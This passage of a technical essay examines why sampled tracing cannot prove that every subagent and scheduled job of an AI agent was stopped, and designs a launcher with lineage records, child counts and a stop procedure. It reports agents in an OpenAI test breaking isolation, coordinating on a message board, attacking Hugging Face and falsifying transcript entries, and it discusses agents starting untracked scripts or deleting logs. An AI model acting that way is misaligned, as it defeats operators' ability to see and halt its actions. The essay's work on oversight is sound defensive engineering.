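None of this helps with a particular tree. At 1% sampling, the estimate for a single request is 2,600 tasks if the store has its trace and 0 if it doesn't. These estimates average 26 over many requests, but none of them is 26. The operator knows that roughly 25.7 million tasks went unrecorded that day but can't identify any of them. Ertl notes that when a program has recorded no span of a trace, nobody looking at the data knows that the trace existed.

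The method also requires every span to have some chance of being recorded. If the store always loses the day-20 jobs, the team will estimate that there were none, however many days of data it collects.

### Looking harder at the same record

A careful reader might notice a gap that a search for orphans misses. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this on the records that agent harnesses write. Harnesses are the programs that run an agent, call its tools and log what it does. They ran five harnesses on 14 software tasks and kept their own ledger, outside the harness, of everything that passed between the harness and the model.

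SWE-agent, a widely used harness, omits some model replies from its records even when researchers do not alter them. When a model makes several tool calls in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records were missing replies because of this or a similar rejection. Each record looked complete and orderly, and the researchers found the gaps only by comparing the records with the ledger. Of the 365 unaltered records they compared in this way, 33 would have misled a reader.

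SWE-agent's omissions come from faulty recording, which we have assumed does not happen in tracing, but the reading test applies to any record with something missing. Dai and colleagues removed, changed or added one item in each of 115 records and asked readers whether somebody had altered them. The AI model that raised the fewest false alarms recognised 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Human annotators, by majority vote, recognised 37% and wrongly suspected 10%. When the researchers had a harness leave out one of its model's replies, the two AI models they asked could not tell these records from honest ones.

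Checking each record against a second one, the ledger, did far better. On another set of runs, for which the researchers had fixed every rule in advance, it caught 64 of 66 alterations and flagged none of the 84 clean records.

Digital signatures and hash chains, in which each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, do not close the gap either. They protect stored entries from later changes but do not cover a record that never reached the store. Dai and colleagues made a harness omit a reply in 14 runs, and its hash chain still verified in all of them.

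Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves why closer reading has a limit. Applied to a shutdown, the argument compares two situations:

1. An agent had 25 descendants. The store has a record of each, and all of them have stopped.
2. The agent had 26 descendants. The store has the same 25 records, and the 26th task, whose record never arrived, is still running.

The store has the same contents in both situations, but the shutdown was complete in the first and incomplete in the second. Any rule that uses only the store must therefore return the same verdict for both, and either "complete" or "incomplete" would be false for one of them. A rule that never returns a false verdict has to return "undecidable".

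Zhao's proof assumes that the party under audit writes its own records and may omit actions but never invents them. A tracing system that loses a span by accident creates the same ambiguity, because the proof depends only on two different histories leaving the same records. Proving that a shutdown was incomplete is much easier, because one live descendant is enough.

Zhao requires a claim of completeness to be supported by evidence that would reveal any action missing from the first record. One source is a second record that the audited party does not control and that every relevant action must reach. For an agent that sends emails, this can be a mail gateway that logs every outgoing email.

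The proof is about certainty, and an operator might accept very good odds instead. Those odds also have to come from a second record.

### What an audit can bound

Financial auditors test whether a company's books are complete by taking items from outside sources, such as third-party confirmations, and looking for each one in the books. Starting from the books would show only that the recorded events took place. An operator could audit a trace store the same way, by drawing task starts at random from another source, such as the job scheduler's database or the operating system's log of new processes, and looking up each one in the store.

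Suppose the operator checks 3,000 random starts and finds every one. If the store lost a share q of all records, the chance of this result would be (1 − q)^3000. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest loss rate that the audit leaves plausible:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ 3000) ≈ 0.1%

By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if m checks find no failures, the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ m with 95% confidence. A loss rate below 0.1% is excellent for most engineering purposes, but in the example service it still allows up to 26,000 unrecorded tasks a day. Lowering that limit to one task a day would take about 78 million checks with no gaps, three times the service's daily number of tasks.

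The limit also depends on how the operator picks the starts. Checking 115 whole trees, which also contain about 3,000 tasks, would be quicker. But if the store tends to lose whole trees, this amounts to only 115 independent checks, and the limit rises to about 2.6% of trees, or 670,000 tasks a day. An audit on a quiet day also puts no limit on what the store loses when an agent starts thousands of tasks in a few seconds.

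An audit that compares traces with a second source can show whether a tracing system is working well. It cannot show that the record of a particular task tree is complete unless the operator checks every task in that tree. Even then, the audit will miss any task that is absent from both the traces and the second source.

### A reconstruction after the Hugging Face incident

An investigation in August 2026 made such a comparison after a real incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them had exchanged messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 took part in the attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two staff members from METR, an organisation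 that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety lab, tried to establish what the agents had done.

They had a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of transcripts, each containing one agent's reasoning and actions. The transcripts came from OpenAI, which had to decide which of the tens of thousands of runs in the test were relevant.

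OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much this selection covered, the investigators took random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the writers of only three of 15 messages about the attack, and a more detailed search by OpenAI found six. OpenAI then repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and estimated that the selection contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The investigators warned in an early draft that they might be missing important events.

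OpenAI then searched more broadly, for every run in the test during that week whose transcript referred to the message board. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, and brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 random messages, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that had written each one:

| Result of the search | Messages |
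|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

From this, METR concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of it. By the same reasoning as in the audit, with one unmatched message in a sample of 100, up to about 4.7% of messages could have come from agents outside the set. With seven messages lacking an exact action, up to about 13% of the activity could be missing from the transcripts.

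Trace sampling caused none of these gaps. The first selection was incomplete because of its search criteria. In the larger set, some transcripts broke off early, and one message appeared on the board about three and a half hours after its agent's transcript ended. Resetting the agents' containers to an earlier state erased other activity, along with the agent's recent history. By a separate estimate, resets erased 3–4% of the agents' activity after they found the board. METR also found deliberately falsified entries, all small in scale, in about 7% of the transcripts.

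The investigators could quantify their coverage only because the board also recorded some of the same actions. With only the 285 transcripts, they would have had no comparable way to learn that about 70% of the activity was missing.

The estimate also cannot account for agents that never used the main board. Some agents communicated elsewhere, including through outside services. An agent that communicated only in those places would be missing from both records, so comparing the records would not reveal it. METR's scans of the transcripts suggested that these other channels carried a small minority of the relevant messages, but the scans could cover only agents already in the set.

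The work took six days on OpenAI's premises over two and a half weeks and used about $400,000 in computing credits, much of it for AI agents that read the transcripts. An operator needs a list of live tasks within minutes during a shutdown.

### Recording every trace

For most services, recording 100% of traces would remove by far the largest source of missing records. An operator with every sampler at 100%, no orphaned spans and drop counters at zero has good reason to think that a trace tree from a quiet day is complete.

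Even at a 100% sampling rate, a trace can be lost or cut short after the decision to record it. X-Ray, for instance, "does not guarantee data completeness", according to AWS's *Amazon X-Ray FAQs*. Connection problems or late data can leave a trace partial. X-Ray then tags it as incomplete, which is useful to an operator, but it cannot tag a trace that never arrived.

Even if a service records everything and 99.99% of its records arrive, about 2,600 of the example's million daily trees are incomplete, and about 2,000 of those contain no orphan. Drop counters that read zero rule out some kinds of loss, but a killed process can lose both its unsent spans and its latest counts.

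Suppose every record arrives and the tree in the store is complete. The store would look the same if one more worker had started and its span had been lost, so the operator still can't show an auditor that the shutdown reached every worker. The team can't measure the delivery rate from the store alone either. It has to compare the store with an independent list of the tasks that started. If that list covers every start and identifies each task's parent, the operator can use it directly for the shutdown.

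## Rules for a lineage record fit for shutdown

An independent list of task starts has to come from a place that every start passes through. Here that place is the launcher, a trusted component that starts tasks for agents and can refuse requests. Agents request subagents, workers and scheduled jobs from it. The launcher keeps its own records, separate from the trace store, and each rule below closes one gap that tracing leaves.

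### Two small records for each task

The launcher writes a start record for each task and an end record once the task is over. In the example, the request arrives at 10:00 on day 0. The records for worker 12, which schedules the day-20 job, might look like this:

| Field | Start record | End record |
|---|---|---|
| Task | worker 12 | worker 12 |
| Parent | subagent 3 | |
| Child number | 2 | |
| Trace ID of the request | 4bf9…4736 | 4bf9…4736 |
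| Time | day 0, 10:00:05 | day 0, 12:00:05 |
| How to stop it | container w-12 on machine 41 | |
| Deadline | day 0, 14:00:05 | |
| Children started | | 1 |

A container is a closed-off environment that an operator can stop along with every program inside it. The launcher chooses the container's name in advance because it writes the start record before the process exists.

These records must be exempt from sampling. The team can still sample its debugging spans at 1%, since the lineage no longer depends on them. The records contain no prompts or outputs, so a company can delete a customer's text without deleting the link between two tasks.

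The start record also covers the period while a task is running, when a trace store has the least information about it. For a scheduled job, the launcher writes the start record as soon as the worker schedules the job, so the day-20 job is on the list from day 0. The end record lets an operator tell live tasks from finished ones.

### Writing the record before the task runs

The launcher starts a task in this order:

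1. It checks that the parent is open, meaning that the parent has a start record but no end record.
2. It stores the new task's start record on disk, on more than one machine.
3. It waits until the storage system confirms the write.
4. It starts the task.

If no confirmation comes, the launcher does not start the task. This prevents gaps caused by full queues, failed exports and killed processes. Killing worker 12 two seconds after it schedules the job no longer destroys the only evidence of the job.

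Databases also log each change before applying it, and *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) recommends a similar record of every tool call and file change an agent makes. One security goal for delegated work in *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) is that infrastructure outside the model must either produce evidence for an action or deny it.

If the launcher crashes between steps 3 and 4, the record lists a task that never ran. After restarting, the launcher finds no container for that task and writes an end record. It has to look for the container before it tries again, because a crash just after step 4 leaves the same records, and a second attempt could run two copies of the task under one ID. If the launcher had started the task before recording it, a crash between the two steps could have left a running task with no record.

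The launcher writes the end record only after confirming that the container has stopped. If the record is late or lost, a finished task appears to be still running and the operator sends it an unnecessary stop command. These errors never leave a running task off the list.

The task itself must not write either record. In most agent software today, the program being examined writes the only account of what it did. Dai and colleagues audited 16 agent frameworks, which are toolkits for building agents, and found that the harness was the only writer in all of them. Thirteen kept nothing an outsider could check, and the other three kept an append-only log that the running program wrote.

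### Counting each parent's children

Writing the start record before launching a task guarantees that the record once existed. A disk fault or careless clean-up can still remove it, and a search may return only part of what the store holds. To make missing records detectable, the launcher numbers each parent's children and writes the total in the parent's end record.

Subagent 3 started five workers, numbered 1 to 5. If a search returns workers 1, 2, 4 and 5, the operator can see from the gap that worker 3 is missing. If it returns workers 1 to 4, there is no gap, but the operator can tell from the total of 5 that worker 5 is missing.

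The launcher keeps the count in the parent's entry and increases it in the same database transaction that stores the child's start record. A transaction takes effect as a whole or not at all, so a failed write cannot leave the count inconsistent with the records.

The total also lets an auditor calculate the fraction of relevant actions that a record contains, which is the measure *Auditable Agents* (2026) uses. An auditor who has only the record cannot calculate this fraction, because the number of missing actions is unknown.

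Signed evidence of a task's ancestry does not provide such a total. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares ways to sign the chain of delegation behind an agent's output, so that an investigator can check who authorised the work. The investigator bases this check on whatever path someone presents. A signed path for worker 11 would prove that subagent 3 started it but would contain no information about workers 12 to 15.

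### Why matching counts prove that the tree is complete

Suppose the store holds the start record of the root, and that for every task it holds, the stated total equals the number of that task's children in the store. Then the store holds every task in the tree. The proof goes level by level, by induction:

1. The root is in the store.
2. Assume that every task d levels below the root is in the store. Take any task X at level d + 1. Its parent is at level d, so the parent is in the store.
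3. The parent's total is the number of children it really had, and the store holds that many of them. It therefore holds all of them, including X.
4. So if the store holds all of level d, it also holds all of level d + 1. Since it holds the root, it holds every level.

For the example request, the operator checks these totals:

| Tasks | Number | Children of each | Children in all |
|---|---|---|---|
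| Orchestrating agent | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Subagents | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Worker 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Other workers | 19 | 0 | 0 |
| Job | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | | 25 |

If the store lost subagent 3 and its five workers, a reader could detect the loss from the orchestrating agent's total of 4. Applied to a shutdown, Zhao's argument meant that a trace store could hold the same records whether an agent had 25 descendants or 26. If the records include totals, they differ between the two cases, because one parent's total is one higher in the second.

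The proof fails if a worker can start something without going through the launcher. For example, if worker 12 starts a background script with an ordinary operating system command, the launcher does not count it. Worker 12's total stays at 1, the store holds one child, and the check passes while the script is still running. The independent record that Zhao requires has the same limit. An operator can nearly close this gap by running every task in a container that cannot start anything outside itself, and by giving only the launcher the credentials to create containers, machines and scheduled jobs. Stopping worker 12's container then also stops the script.

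The check also fails if the launcher does not count the starts itself as they happen. If it instead counted the start records in the store after subagent 3 finished, and the store had lost one of the five, the total would be 4 and would match the 4 remaining records. Asking the subagent for the number is no better, because a compromised subagent could report any number.

The root has no parent to count it, so the operator has to confirm it separately, for example from the log of incoming requests. To stop one subagent, the operator treats that subagent as the root.

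Work that an agent hands to another company is harder to cover. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever operates the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates the agents, responsible for keeping audit trails coherent across organisations. The launcher can record a call to another company's agent as one child. The record includes the tasks below that child only if the other company also runs a launcher and shares its totals.

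### Deleting a tree

The launcher may delete a tree only when no task in it is open and the audit period has passed since the last one ended. It keeps a count of open tasks for each tree, adding one for each start record and subtracting one for each end record. Only an open task can start others, so once the count reaches zero it stays there.

After two hours, the waiting job is the only open task in the example tree, and no tasks are open after day 20. If the operator allows one day to notice a problem and 180 days for an audit, the launcher deletes the tree after day 201. Because the retention period starts when the last descendant ends, the operator doesn't have to guess the longest possible delay between a task and its last descendant, as a fixed window would require.

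A single waiting job can keep the records of a very large tree in the store. An operator who wants to delete some of those records earlier must keep at least the ID and the parent's ID of every finished task that still has live descendants. In the example, those tasks are worker 12, subagent 3 and the orchestrating agent. Without worker 12's entry, nothing connects the job to subagent 3. To keep the counts checkable, the launcher must also keep the totals and leave a small marker in place of each deleted child.

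*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for AI agents, also counts retention from the end of the work. It recommends keeping records for at least 12 months after a session closes if the system is high-risk under the EU's AI Act, and for at least 6 months otherwise. But parallel branches of an agent's work have separate sessions, each with its own closing date, so the parent's retention period can end while a child is still working.

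Sharif also proposes tombstones, which replace records that a company has to delete for privacy. A tombstone keeps the deleted record's ID and its place in the log but not its content, so a tombstone for a delegation record would lose the reference to the child's session. To preserve lineage, the tombstone should keep that reference too and omit the rest of the content.

### Deadlines and renewals

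A job that schedules its own next run keeps its tree open forever. To prevent this, the launcher gives every task a deadline and stops the task when the deadline passes. It also sets a deadline for the whole tree, and no task may run past it. Extending a deadline requires approval from outside the tree, either from a person or under a policy that the agents cannot change. The launcher records each extension with the new deadline and the name of the person or policy that approved it.

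Suppose the example tree has a limit of 90 days and the job repeats every 20 days. Copies run on days 20, 40, 60 and 80. On day 80, the launcher blocks the copy due on day 100, so the tree ends and the audit period begins. If somebody decides the job is still useful and extends the limit to 180 days, the tree stays open and the launcher keeps every link back to worker 12. The job cannot continue past day 90 without approval from outside the tree.

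Deadlines also end tasks that the record missed. Tasks need credentials to call the model and other services. Suppose the launcher issues credentials that expire after an hour and replaces them only for tasks with an open start record. A script that bypassed the launcher gets none of its own, and any it borrows from its parent stop working within an hour after the parent ends. A script that needs no credentials can run until its container or machine reaches a time limit, so the operator has to set those limits too.

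Some proposed formats can already include deadlines. Sharif's delegation records can carry a time limit, and *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives an example in which a subagent is allowed to send email for 29 minutes.

### Stopping the example request

Suppose an operator decides at 11:00 on day 0 to stop everything the request started. The five agents have finished, the 20 workers are running, and worker 12 is about to schedule the job. Stopping the orchestrating agent would have no effect because it has already ended. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* states, "Killing the parent does not recall the children."

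The operator follows four steps:

1. Block the request, so that the launcher refuses every new start under it.
2. List all start records under the request that have no end record.
3. Stop every task on the list and cancel any waiting jobs. The launcher writes an end record for each one it confirms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

The block prevents a race between the operator and the tasks:

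| Time | Without the block | With the block |
|---|---|---|
| 11:00:00 | operator lists 20 open workers | operator blocks the request |
| 11:00:01 | worker 12 schedules the job | launcher refuses to schedule the job |
| 11:00:02 | operator stops the 20 workers | operator lists and stops the 20 workers |
| 11:00:05 | operator reports success | second list is empty |
| Day 20 | the job runs | nothing runs |

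A second list would also have found the job, but repeating the list is not enough on its own if agents keep starting tasks. If each of 20 tasks starts one more before the operator stops it, the next list will again have 20 tasks. Once new tasks are blocked, the number of open tasks can only fall.

The block must also cover starts that are already under way. A launcher might check for a block, find none, and then store its start record after the operator has read the list. If the launcher makes the check and the write in a single transaction, the start is either recorded before the block and appears on the list, or it fails. Without that transaction, the operator cannot trust an empty list until every start in progress has finished or timed out. The operator should also read the list from the main database, because a copy may be a few seconds behind.

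To stop only subagent 3 and let the other 15 workers continue, the operator blocks that subagent instead of the request. Before starting a new task, the launcher follows the parent IDs up from the task that requested it and refuses if that task or any of its ancestors is blocked.

A task on a machine that the operator cannot reach stays on the list. The operator can withdraw the task's credentials, but the shutdown is incomplete until somebody confirms that the task has stopped.

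When the list is empty, the operator checks the totals and can then make an auditable claim. Zhao calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. Here the policy is the stop order, the claim is that every task started under this request had ended by 11:00:05, and the evidence is the launcher's records and the machines' lists of containers. The auditor accepts the claim if the totals match, every start has an end, and no start could have bypassed the launcher. The auditor rejects it if even one descendant is still running, and can't decide if a record is missing. The auditor would find 25 starts, 25 ends and one refusal.

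### Checking the launcher against other lists

The launcher's records cannot reveal a task that got around the launcher. To find one, the operator has to compare them with lists that other systems keep:

| Other list | Tasks it can reveal | Tasks it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | waiting jobs | tasks that start at once |
| Credentials in use | tasks with their own access to a service | tasks that borrow credentials or need none |
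| Billing for model calls | tasks that use the model | scripts that never call it |
| Containers and processes on each machine | running tasks | waiting jobs and work on outside machines |

Zhao recommends comparing the open start records with the list of waiting jobs and running containers in both directions. A waiting job or running container without an open start record is a task that the launcher missed. An open start record with no matching job or container may belong to a task that crashed or never ran, or that list may be incomplete.

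Each task should have its own credentials, or comparing the agent's log with other systems' records may be inconclusive. In a teaching example, Zhao describes an agent whose signed log contains three emails and a mail gateway that delivered four. The fourth came from an account that a person may also have used, so the auditor cannot tell whether the agent sent it.

A model provider can supply a useful second list of calls because every call to its model passes through its servers. In one set of tests by Dai and colleagues, the provider's stored copy of each call exactly matched the researchers' own ledger.

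The two lists also have to describe the same moment. The example service starts about 300 tasks per second, so lists taken ten seconds apart would differ by about 3,000 starts even if the launcher had missed nothing. The operator can avoid most false alarms by comparing only tasks that are at least a minute old and checking the younger ones in the next round.

### Protecting the records from later changes

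Someone with access to the store could delete worker 12's start record and lower subagent 3's total from 5 to 4 so that the counts still match. A tamper-evident log makes such changes detectable.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tamper-evident log for cases where nobody can trust the program that keeps it. Auditors challenge that program to prove that a particular entry is still present and that the current log is consistent with the log they saw earlier.

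The method uses hashes, short fingerprints that change whenever the data change. The log computes a hash of each entry, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single root hash that depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is present, the log supplies the hashes needed to recompute the root from that entry. The number of hashes in a proof grows only with the logarithm of the number of entries. For the example's 52 million start and end records a day, a proof needs about 26 hashes, or 832 bytes if each hash has 32 bytes.

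Crosby and Wallach measured more than 1,750 new events and 8,000 audits per second, while the example's launcher would write about 600 records per second. Certificate Transparency, the public log of certificates that identify websites, uses the same kind of tree (Nordberg, 2014, *Auditable logs?*).

The altered records of worker 12 and subagent 3 no longer match yesterday's root hash, so an auditor who holds that hash can detect the change. The auditor needs a separate copy because an operator who controls every copy could rebuild the whole tree around the false entries. *Verifiable AI Provenance Framework (VAP)* (Kamimura, 2026) therefore suggests regularly publishing the root hash to systems outside the operator's control. The launcher can still delete expired trees if it keeps the hashes of the deleted entries.

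Kamimura also argues that these proofs let an auditor detect omitted records. This is true of records removed after the log accepted them, but not of a start that nobody submitted. Crosby and Wallach assume that the programs submitting events are honest, and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a tamper-evident log for agents, excludes completeness from its goals. Agents may also try to delete their records, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reports that a centre at the US standards agency NIST has called for logs that agents cannot tamper with. A tamper-evident log meets that need, but it protects the launcher's totals only after the launcher has written them correctly.

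### What OpenTelemetry can supply

A team that already uses OpenTelemetry can build part of this with it. The launcher can create one short span just before it starts a task and another after the task ends, because the library exports only finished spans. An always-on sampler records these spans even when the caller's sampled flag is 00. A separate collector pipeline, with no sampling or rate limits, can carry them to a store with its own retention rule. In Go, the launcher can also use a queue that waits for space instead of dropping spans.

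A launcher that relies on OpenTelemetry to export spans cannot tell whether the store has the record, so it cannot refuse to start a task when storage fails. The call that ends a span returns no result. If an export fails, OpenTelemetry's Go library leaves retries to the exporter and passes any remaining error to a general error handler. OpenTelemetry's *OTLP Specification 1.4.0*, which governs how programs send their data, requires a program to drop data that the receiver has permanently rejected, for instance because it could not read the data. A collector may also report success before it has passed the span on.

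The Go library counts each span's direct children, which resembles the launcher's total. But the count covers only spans created in the same program, and OpenTelemetry's export format has no field for it. An orchestrating agent's count would leave out subagents that run on other machines.

Some contributors want to add proper audit records to OpenTelemetry. A 2024 proposal for a working group on audit logging noted that the subject was outside the project's scope (OpenTelemetry, 2024). ApeiroRA, an open-source cloud project, followed it with a trial system, *Audit Log Proof of Concept for OpenTelemetry*. One design in ApeiroRA's *Tier-1 Audit Log Processing and Security Proposals* makes the application wait for the result of each send, which slows it down but exposes failures at once. *Add initial audit logging pipeline (API, SDK, OTLP exporter, and autoconfigure)* (hilmarf, 2026), a code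 proposal from April 2026, would add receipts for audit records to a separate copy of the Java library. If a receipt confirmed durable storage, a launcher could wait for it before starting a task.

Until such a feature is ready, it is simpler for the launcher to write to a database directly and send a copy to the tracing system for debugging.

### Proposals and standards for agent records

Several authors have submitted drafts on agent records to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and most of these are individual proposals that the IETF has not adopted. For example, *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) proposes that an independent custodian store signed records of an agent's important actions. The table compares three of the drafts with the rules above.

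| Draft | Who writes the record | When | What can reveal a missing record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif | the agent, or preferably an independent component | before any delegation, if the system is high-risk | a chain of hashes and a record count at the end of the session |
| Emirdag | the agent's operator | after the action | a sequence number for each agent |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | each participant, with a separate auditing service | during the work, for later audits | records from the other participants |

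Sharif's draft comes closest. It has no child count, but an auditor could instead count the delegation records in a complete session, provided that every subagent start produces one. Emirdag's draft covers actions such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data. Its listed action types don't include starting a subagent, although operators may add their own.

Kühlewind and Birkholz exclude the use of their records for live control from their draft's scope, so it has no equivalent of the block in the stop procedure. They also acknowledge that their design cannot help when a service refuses to record what happened. Hood (2026), in *AGTP-LOG*, describes a log of each agent's creation, status changes and revocation, and its entries would be much like start and end records.

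AIMS, an IETF working group draft on AI agent identity, requires tamper-evident audit records. Zhao observes that none of the draft's minimum fields would reveal an unrecorded event.

Formal standards are further along but broader. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, the future standard 24970, covers event logging in AI systems generally and had reached its final draft stage by the end of August 2026. The draft European standard EN 18229-1 refers to it. According to VDE, a German technical association, the European draft sets requirements for choosing which events to log and for monitoring systems after release. It was still awaiting approval at the end of September.

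Zhao reports that an EU regulation of 8 July 2026 postponed the AI Act's logging duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

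## Recording every request with less data

Sampling forces a team to either lose most requests or pay to store them all. Since 2022, researchers have built several tracing systems meant to avoid that choice, and security researchers have worked for longer on a similar problem with operating system logs of running programs. An operator without a launcher could use one of these methods for lineage only if it kept every parent-child link while reducing the data stored.

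### Hindsight: keeping everything for about a minute

Hindsight, the system that Zhang and colleagues built, works like a dashboard camera that films constantly but saves the footage only after a jolt. Writing spans to a machine's own memory costs very little. Most of the expense comes from sending and processing them, so Hindsight records every request and collects only a few:

1. Every program writes its trace data to a pool of shared memory on its own machine, 1 GB by default.
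2. The request leaves a breadcrumb on each machine it visits, which is the address of the machine it came from. A program can also leave the address of a machine it is about to call.
3. If a program notices a symptom, such as an error or an unusual delay, it fires a trigger that contains the trace ID.
4. A coordinator follows the breadcrumbs from that machine to every other machine that worked on the request. In the tests this took less than a tenth of a second, even under heavy overload.
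5. Each of these machines sends its part of the trace to the collector.

When the pool is 80% full, a helper program on the machine deletes traces that nobody has triggered, starting with the one that has been inactive longest.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated system of 93 services, modelled on production traces from Alibaba. They marked a random 1% of requests as edge cases and measured how many of those traces each method captured without gaps.

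| Method | Loss of peak throughput | Edge cases captured whole | Highest network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head sampling at 1% | close to none | about 1% | 1.4 MB per second |
| Tail sampling | 14% | about 100% at 1,000 requests per second, 28% at 3,000 | 78 MB per second |
| Hindsight | under 3.5% | 99–100% at every load | 2.6 MB per second |

The tail sampler, which ran in OpenTelemetry's collector, did badly because the programs' queues overflowed. At peak load, 98.8% of the traces it captured had gaps. Making the programs wait for the collector to accept each span helped the sampler catch more edge cases but cut peak throughput by 42%.

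Two features of Hindsight would help in a shutdown. A trigger needs only a trace ID, so a team could build a tool that lets an operator fire one by hand for an agent that has shown no symptoms. Hindsight also keeps trace data in memory outside the program, where it survives a crash, so killing a worker would not destroy its unsent spans.

The operator has to act before the machines overwrite their data, though. Zhang and colleagues call this window the event horizon and estimate it at around one minute for the default pool. In a test that produced 330 MB of trace data per second, it was 5.2 seconds. The machine with the shortest horizon sets the limit for the whole trace.

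If an operator fires a trigger on one of the example's workers an hour into its run, that worker's machine still holds its latest data, because each model call makes the trace active again. But the five agents finished in the first 20 seconds, and the machines that ran them deleted their part of the trace and its breadcrumbs long ago. The coordinator can't follow the trail from this worker to the other 19, because that trail goes through those machines.

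The horizon grows in proportion to memory. Extending it from one minute to the 20 days before the scheduled job runs would take about 29 terabytes for each program.

Without an operator to trigger collection, Hindsight depends on a symptom. Like a tail sampler, it can therefore miss the subagent that sends files to an unknown address without showing any symptoms. Hindsight has a trigger for rare labels, which could catch the address if somebody has set it up. A team could also fire a trigger at the start of every agent run. Hindsight passes triggers along with the request, so it would collect later tasks too, but for agents this amounts to head sampling at 100% and doesn't reduce the data collected.

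Triggers also have rate limits. In one test, a faulty trigger fired on half of all requests while each machine could send only 1 MB per second. The machines ranked traces by the same calculation on the trace ID, so they all dropped the same ones, and nearly all the traces from two rarer triggers arrived whole. This is sensible for debugging, but an agent run that fires thousands of triggers could lose entire trees.

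### Mint: an outline of every trace

Sampling also discards traces that engineers later look for. At Alibaba, which combined head and tail sampling, 27.17% of trace searches during 30 days in early 2024 found nothing because a sampler had dropped the trace, according to *Mint* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Keeping every trace was impractical because one of the company's e-commerce systems produced more than 20 million gigabytes of traces a day.

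The Mint system relies on most traces being similar. A helper program on each machine splits every span into a pattern, such as the fixed wording of a database query, and its parameters, such as the customer number in that query. It then records how the spans on that machine nest inside one another and stores each distinct arrangement once. In one Alibaba service, 146,985 traces contained only 11 span patterns in 8 arrangements.

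Mint attaches a Bloom filter to each arrangement to record which traces had it. A Bloom filter is a compact table of bits that can show whether an ID is on a list but cannot reproduce the list. It always matches a stored ID but sometimes also matches one that was never stored, and Mint sets the rate of these false matches to 1%. Mint sends the parameters to the trace store only for selected traces, such as those with errors, extreme values or rare arrangements.

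Huang and colleagues compared Mint with full tracing on two open-source test systems, an online shop with 10 services and a railway ticket system with 45. They marked 5% of requests as abnormal, and Mint kept those in full. On average, Mint used 2.7% of the storage and 4.2% of the network traffic that full tracing did. During 14 days of monitoring at Alibaba, it returned at least an outline of every trace engineers searched for.

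Mint keeps exact ancestry for the selected traces. For all others, it stores a pattern ID for each span instead of the span's own ID and its parent's, and returns what Huang and colleagues call an approximate trace, with blanks in the text and ranges in place of numbers. Mint joins the parts of a trace from different machines by matching the operation that leaves one part with the operation that enters another.

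This works well when each operation happens once. In the example tree, all four subagents call the same "start worker" operation and all 20 workers start from it, so any worker could belong to any subagent. The number of workers is also uncertain. Adding a trace ID to a Bloom filter a second time doesn't change the filter, so two identical workers on one machine may produce the same record as one.

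False matches cause further trouble for an operator who is looking for a waiting or long-delayed job. Mint's default filter has 4 KB, or 32,768 bits, and a 1% error rate takes about 9.6 bits per ID:

32,768 ÷ 9.6 ≈ 3,400 trace IDs per filter

The example service's scheduled jobs would fill about 290 such filters a day, or roughly 5,900 in 20 days. If an operator searches all of them for one trace ID, about 59 will match by mistake and one correctly. Mint normally removes false matches by checking whether the neighbouring parts of the trace fit, but here they always fit because every trace in the example contains a worker that schedules a job.

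A filter also helps only after it reaches the store, and Mint sends each one when it is full. If a single machine handled all the example's requests, its filter would fill in about five minutes. With ten machines, each filter would take almost 50 minutes to fill, and a machine that failed in the meantime would lose its unsent list.

Mint's compression is more promising for lineage than its outlines. On six sets of Alibaba traces, it made the data 23 to 45 times smaller without dropping anything, and engineers could still search the result directly. A team that used only Mint's compression would keep every link. The savings might be smaller for OpenTelemetry's spans, because each contains an 8-byte random ID that no compression can shorten. At a ratio of 45, a 500-byte span would have to fit into 11 bytes, and the ID would take up 8 of them.

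### Autoscope: dropping spans that the code implies

A sampler can also keep some of the spans in every trace, which preserves more than an outline but less than the whole trace. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called Autoscope that does this. It analyses a program's source code to find function calls that always happen together. If a ticket program that looks up a first-class seat always goes on to reserve one, a span for either call is enough to infer the other. Autoscope keeps at least one span from each group, preferring spans with unusual durations, and can later rebuild the rest of the trace from the code.

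Wu and colleagues ran Autoscope on about 45,700 traces from the railway ticket system and a test version of a social network, after introducing faults such as network delays and program errors. It cut the data by 81.2% and kept 98.1% of the spans affected by the faults. The best whole-trace sampler, limited to the same amount of data, kept 92.3%. When the researchers sampled spans without using the code, tools that search for the cause of a fault did worse than with any whole-trace sampler.

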